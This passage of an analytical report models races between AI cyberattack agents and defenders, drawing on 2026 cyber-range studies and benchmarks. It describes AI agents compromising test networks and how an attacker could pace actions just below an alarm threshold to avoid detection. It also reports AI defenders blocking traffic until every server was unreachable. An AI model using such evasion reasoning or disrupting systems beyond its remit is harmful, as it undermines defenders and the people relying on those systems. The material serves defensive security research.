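Four 20-minute approvals take 80 minutes out of the four hours. For 2,000 actions, the break-even speed rises from 500 to 750 actions an hour, and the attacker's overall chance of success drops to 66%. If the attacker has to wait overnight for a single approval, they can't finish within the four hours at any speed.

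Here $q$ is the share of actions that achieve nothing. These wasted actions multiply the attacker's work by $1/(1-q)$, as Claude's false findings did for GTG-1002. If half of all actions are wasted, the attacker wins 58% of the time. Counts from the Hugging Face logs already include failures, so they don't need this correction.

Test networks give some idea of $q$. For *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight networks with 156 internal machines, only 43 of them on a route the attacker had to follow. They found that AI agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness. An attacker who spread the work evenly over all the machines would waste 72% of it, which lowers the chance of winning to 43%. But Liu and colleagues chose that mix of machines, so the 72% is an assumption too. Defenders can raise $q$ by adding decoys, which, as *LLM-Based Penetration Testing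 in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes, may use up a substantial part of an agent's budget.

*VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network of 100 machines to compare rules for deciding which weaknesses to patch first. Threat intelligence determined which products the simulated attackers could target. The study ran 100 one-year episodes for every combination of attacker, network layout, rule and effort.

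One attacker, based on the Chinese group APT41, always succeeded when nobody patched anything. In a layered network, it succeeded in 83% of episodes when defenders patched the most severe weaknesses first with high effort. It succeeded in only 56% when they protected the most important machines first with low effort, although each patch took three times as long. Varying only the speed of patching under a single rule would not have shown this. The result also depends on the attacker. Another, based on APT28, needed only one kind of action against its final targets, and it succeeded in 81% of episodes even when defenders protected the most important machines first with high effort.

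The race model also assumes that the attacker always attacks. In a Stackelberg model, the defender moves first and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares fixed repair times with a defender who can invest in faster repair. Faster repair reduced the expected time in a compromised state from 0.79 to 0.30, partly because attacking became less worthwhile. The units are abstract, so the figures can't be used in a model that runs in hours. But they are a reason to think a shorter $C$ may lower the number of attacks as well as the share that succeed.

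### When faster is worse

So far in the simulation, going faster has never hurt the attacker. Suppose the defender adds an alarm that goes off above 1,000 actions an hour and cuts containment time from four hours to 30 minutes. The alarm threshold and the shorter containment time are both assumptions.

| Speed, actions an hour | Attacker's chance without the alarm | Attacker's chance with the alarm |
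|---|---|---|
| 163 | 12% | 12% |
| 500 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 48% |
| 7,200 | 100% | 86% |

An attacker who needs 2,000 actions now wins at speeds between 500 and 1,000 actions an hour, loses between 1,000 and 4,000, and wins again above 4,000, so there is no longer a single break-even speed. The attacker's chance of winning, averaged over the whole range of speeds, drops from 76% to 47%.

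That average assumes the attacker doesn't know about the alarm. An attacker who does know can stay at 1,000 an hour and win 90% of the time, more often than at full speed. Speeds from past incidents would then be a poor guide, because the attackers in those reports were not trying to stay below this limit.

Whether speed raises the risk of detection depends on how the alarm works. Let the expected number of alarms per hour be $kr^m$. Over an attack that lasts $A/r$ hours, the expected total is

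$$kr^m \times \frac{A}{r} = kAr^{m-1}$$

If each action has the same small chance of causing an alarm, $m$ is 1 and the attacker's speed doesn't change the expected number of alarms. At one alarm per thousand actions, an attacker who needs 2,000 actions has an 86% chance of causing at least one alarm. Going faster then helps the attacker, because it leaves defenders less time to respond. Speed leads to more alarms only when $m$ is above 1, as with a limit on failed logins per minute.

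Bait can detect an attacker regardless of its speed. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested fake credentials that raised an alert when used. In the first study, an AI attacker never touched the bait because a genuine leaked credential already gave it the access it needed. When bait replaced the genuine leak, the attacker used it in 19 of 20 defended sessions. If using bait ends the attack at once, the attacker's chance of winning the race stays at 76% in the first arrangement but falls to about 4% in the second. In another test, however, the defence cut off a legitimate AI agent that chose the bait over the credential it had been given.

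### Checking the speeds against experiments

Experiments with AI attackers can test some of these inputs. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four language models 100 times each against the same deliberately weak server. Dividing the total steps in each batch by its length, including pauses between runs, gives 116 to 218 steps an hour. Liu and colleagues allowed at most 500 steps inside their networks, and their six systems took 81 to 111 minutes on average, so none can have averaged more than 372 steps an hour.

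These figures are for single agents or systems, while the Hugging Face mean covers about 700 agents, so the match with 163 is partly a coincidence. They still make the top of the speed range look high for a single agent. Reaching a mean of 7,200 an hour would take at least 20 systems like those of Liu and colleagues, working in parallel without interfering with one another. With speeds from 116 to 372 an hour, the attacker wins the race only about 22% of the time.

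Faster models would not raise these speeds in proportion. In Erdem's experiment, waiting for the model took a median of 4.5% to 31% of the running time, depending on the model. Running tools took most of the rest. A model that answered ten times as fast would have increased the speed by between 4% and 39%.

### An AI defender on two test networks

A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines built for exercises. Researchers can measure time to goal there directly, without estimating $A$ or $r$. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) used two commercial ranges, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a military exercise involving a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker was a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It first faced no active defender, then a defender running the same model, and finally one running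 alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the authors work. The defenders knew the network, had administrator passwords and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Range | Active defender | Duration | Machines fully compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
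| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None, several sessions | About 48 h in total | 16, including some beyond the original 15 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The undefended time of 4 hours 11 minutes is close to the assumed four-hour limit, but whether the attacker wins depends on its goal. In the company run against alias2-mini, the attacker took over the outer firewall within 15 minutes and copied the central account system's passwords after 1 hour 44 minutes. It would have met the four-hour limit if its goal were the passwords, but not if its goal were 11 machines.

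The Opus defender roughly tripled the attack's duration without containing it. It changed passwords, so the attacker had to find the new ones. In the race model, this raises $A$ and leaves $C$ unchanged. Tripling every value of $A$ lowers the attacker's chance of success from 76% to 48%, about as much as cutting containment time from 4 hours to 80 minutes. A model in which defenders can only stop attacks, not slow them, would omit this effect.

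Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report a 45% drop in compromised machines, from 11 to 6. But the attacker also ended with 6 in its first undefended session, when some workstations crashed. The longer duration is better evidence of the defender's effect, though it compares one defended run with the faster of two undefended ones. The threefold increase also depends on which event counts as the end of the attack, since the attacker copied the central passwords about 4.5 hours into the 12-hour run.

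On the military range, the attacker compromised 16 machines without a defender and none with one, but this comparison exaggerates the defender's effect because the undefended attacker had about 48 hours. In its shortest undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, it compromised only three machines. The Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and finished blocking it 16 minutes later, so $C$ is 48 minutes and the attacker has a 34% chance of winning in the race model. The alias2-mini defender never detected the attack and put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place at the start, kept the attacker out.

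The monitoring software on the military range produced 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before detection, or about 7,800 an hour. That rate is above the model's speed range, but it measures alerts rather than the attacker's actions.

Another part of the study used simpler simulated company networks and 60-minute sessions. With no defender, the attacker captured 20 of 30 digital flags on the largest of the networks used to test defences. It captured none when there was a defender on every machine or a single defender controlling them all. The defenders did this by blocking so much network traffic that every server became unreachable, which a working company could not accept. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* describes a scoring method that penalises such disruption. Over 134 episodes, the agent that best limited the attacker's gains also had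 the highest defence costs, and a different agent had the best overall score.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so they probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. The attacking model is also no longer among the strongest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's own ranges.

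### Twenty runs, two networks

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reused the same two ranges with five attacker profiles. Each profile drew on MITRE's public page about a real espionage or sabotage group and served as instructions for Claude Opus 4.6. Each profile ran once against each of the two defender models on each range, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

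All ten runs on the company range ended in compromise, with 2 to 12 machines lost, while all ten on the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. If the range made no difference and the runs were independent, chance would produce a split this complete about once in 92,000 tries.

The split is strong evidence that the military range was harder for this attacker. Balassone and colleagues attribute the outcome solely to network layout, but the ranges also differed in other ways, including the default passwords that attackers exploited on the company range. The twenty runs also covered only two layouts. Separating the effects of layout and passwords would require one range with the company's layout and the military's passwords, and another with the military's layout and the company's passwords.

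The split also depends on how Balassone and colleagues classified two runs. They counted a run as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the central account system or took at least three machines by moving through the network. They counted it as a defence if the defender lost no machines, or lost one and the attacker moved no further. A run with two machines lost may meet neither definition. They counted one such run on the company range as a win for the attacker, and another on the military range as a defence because the breach came after the defender's session had ended.

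Detection time was a poor guide to the result. The fastest detection on the company range took eight minutes, and the attacker still went on to compromise 12 machines. In another run, the attacker took over the whole account system in 84 minutes without the defender noticing. A modeller should therefore set $C$ from the time a defender takes to stop the attacker, which can be much longer than the time to the first alert.

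The profiles affected which techniques the agents used more than how carefully they worked. On the company range, 55–80% of the observed techniques were on the official list for the group in the agent's profile. But none of the agents used the usual methods of hiding their traffic or removing traces, even when their profile described a stealthy group. A description in MITRE's catalogue is therefore not enough to make a simulated attacker as slow and cautious as the real one.

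### What a few runs can establish

A single run is weak evidence of how often an attack succeeds. The equation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95% on an attacker's success rate after a single failure, and 26% after ten independent failures. Eleven machines compromised in one session count as one result, so they don't make the estimate of the success rate more reliable.

Erdem's 400 runs show how much the results of a repeated attack can vary. The attackers exploited all three weak services on the server in 25 to 85 of 100 runs, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini did so in 56. If its true success rate were 56%, three runs would all succeed or all fail about 26% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the attacker always or never succeeds. Earlier studies typically used between one and ten runs per model. Even 100 runs leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

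More runs don't correct for a faulty set-up. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, and overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short the other 39, so it succeeded in every run that wasn't interrupted. The choice between 61% and 100% as the success rate depends on whether the simulated attacker relies on a commercial service that can fail.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, averaging three attempts reversed the ranking of two models. On a single attempt inside the networks, Qwen-3.7-Max solved 19.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 12.2%. Over three attempts, Claude averaged 15.0% and Qwen averaged 13.0%.

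### Replaying real incidents

Experiments based on real incidents don't necessarily have realistic speeds. *SIR-Bench* contains 794 test cases that engineers at Amazon's cloud division derived from 129 real incident patterns. The cases preserve the causal order of the attacker's actions, which can inform a simulation's sequence of steps, but they compress the timing, so they can't be used to set $r$ or $T$.

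The 794 cases are also not independent incidents, because a language model produced about six from each pattern by varying details such as resource names, regions and techniques. Security engineers rejected around 15% of the variations.

The benchmark does test a step the race model omits, which is recognising a real attack. The tested agent correctly identified 97.1% of the attacks. If the defender never contains the attacks it fails to recognise, the 2.9% miss rate raises the attacker's chance of winning the race only from 76.2% to 76.9%. False alarms could matter more, because the agent treated 85 of 319 harmless cases (26.6%) as attacks. If people have to review each of these before they reach the real attack, $C$ grows by an amount the benchmark does not measure.
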